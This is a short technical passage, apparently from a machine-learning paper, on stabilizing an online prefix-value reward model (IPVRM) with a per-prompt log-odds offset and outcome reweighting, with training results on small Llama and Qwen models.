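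In the online version of IPVRM, the prefix-value model of Gao and colleagues, the loss adds an offset to the model's score. The offset is the log-odds of the prompt's current success rate, estimated from the latest answers to that prompt. In the example, it would rise from −1.386 to 0.614 over training. With this offset, the model has to learn only which partial answers are better or worse than usual for that prompt. A second adjustment gives more weight to rare outcomes, such as wrong answers to easy prompts.

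With Llama 3.2 1B, updating IPVRM without either of these adjustments reduced its accuracy almost to chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. Either adjustment alone stabilized training, and both together worked best. With Qwen3-0.6B, they raised the policy's average accuracy from 15.4% to 16.7%.

Training improved without calibrated scores. The offset removes the prompt's overall success rate from the score, and the weighting removes it again by giving correct and wrong answers equal total weight. Without the margin in the loss, the ideal score for a partial answer would be its own log-odds of success minus twice the prompt's. At a current success rate of 64.9%, a typical partial answer would score −0.614, which corresponds to a probability of 35%. Recovering the current success rate would require adding the offset back twice, and converting that to the reference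 success rate or V* would still require λ or reference rollouts.
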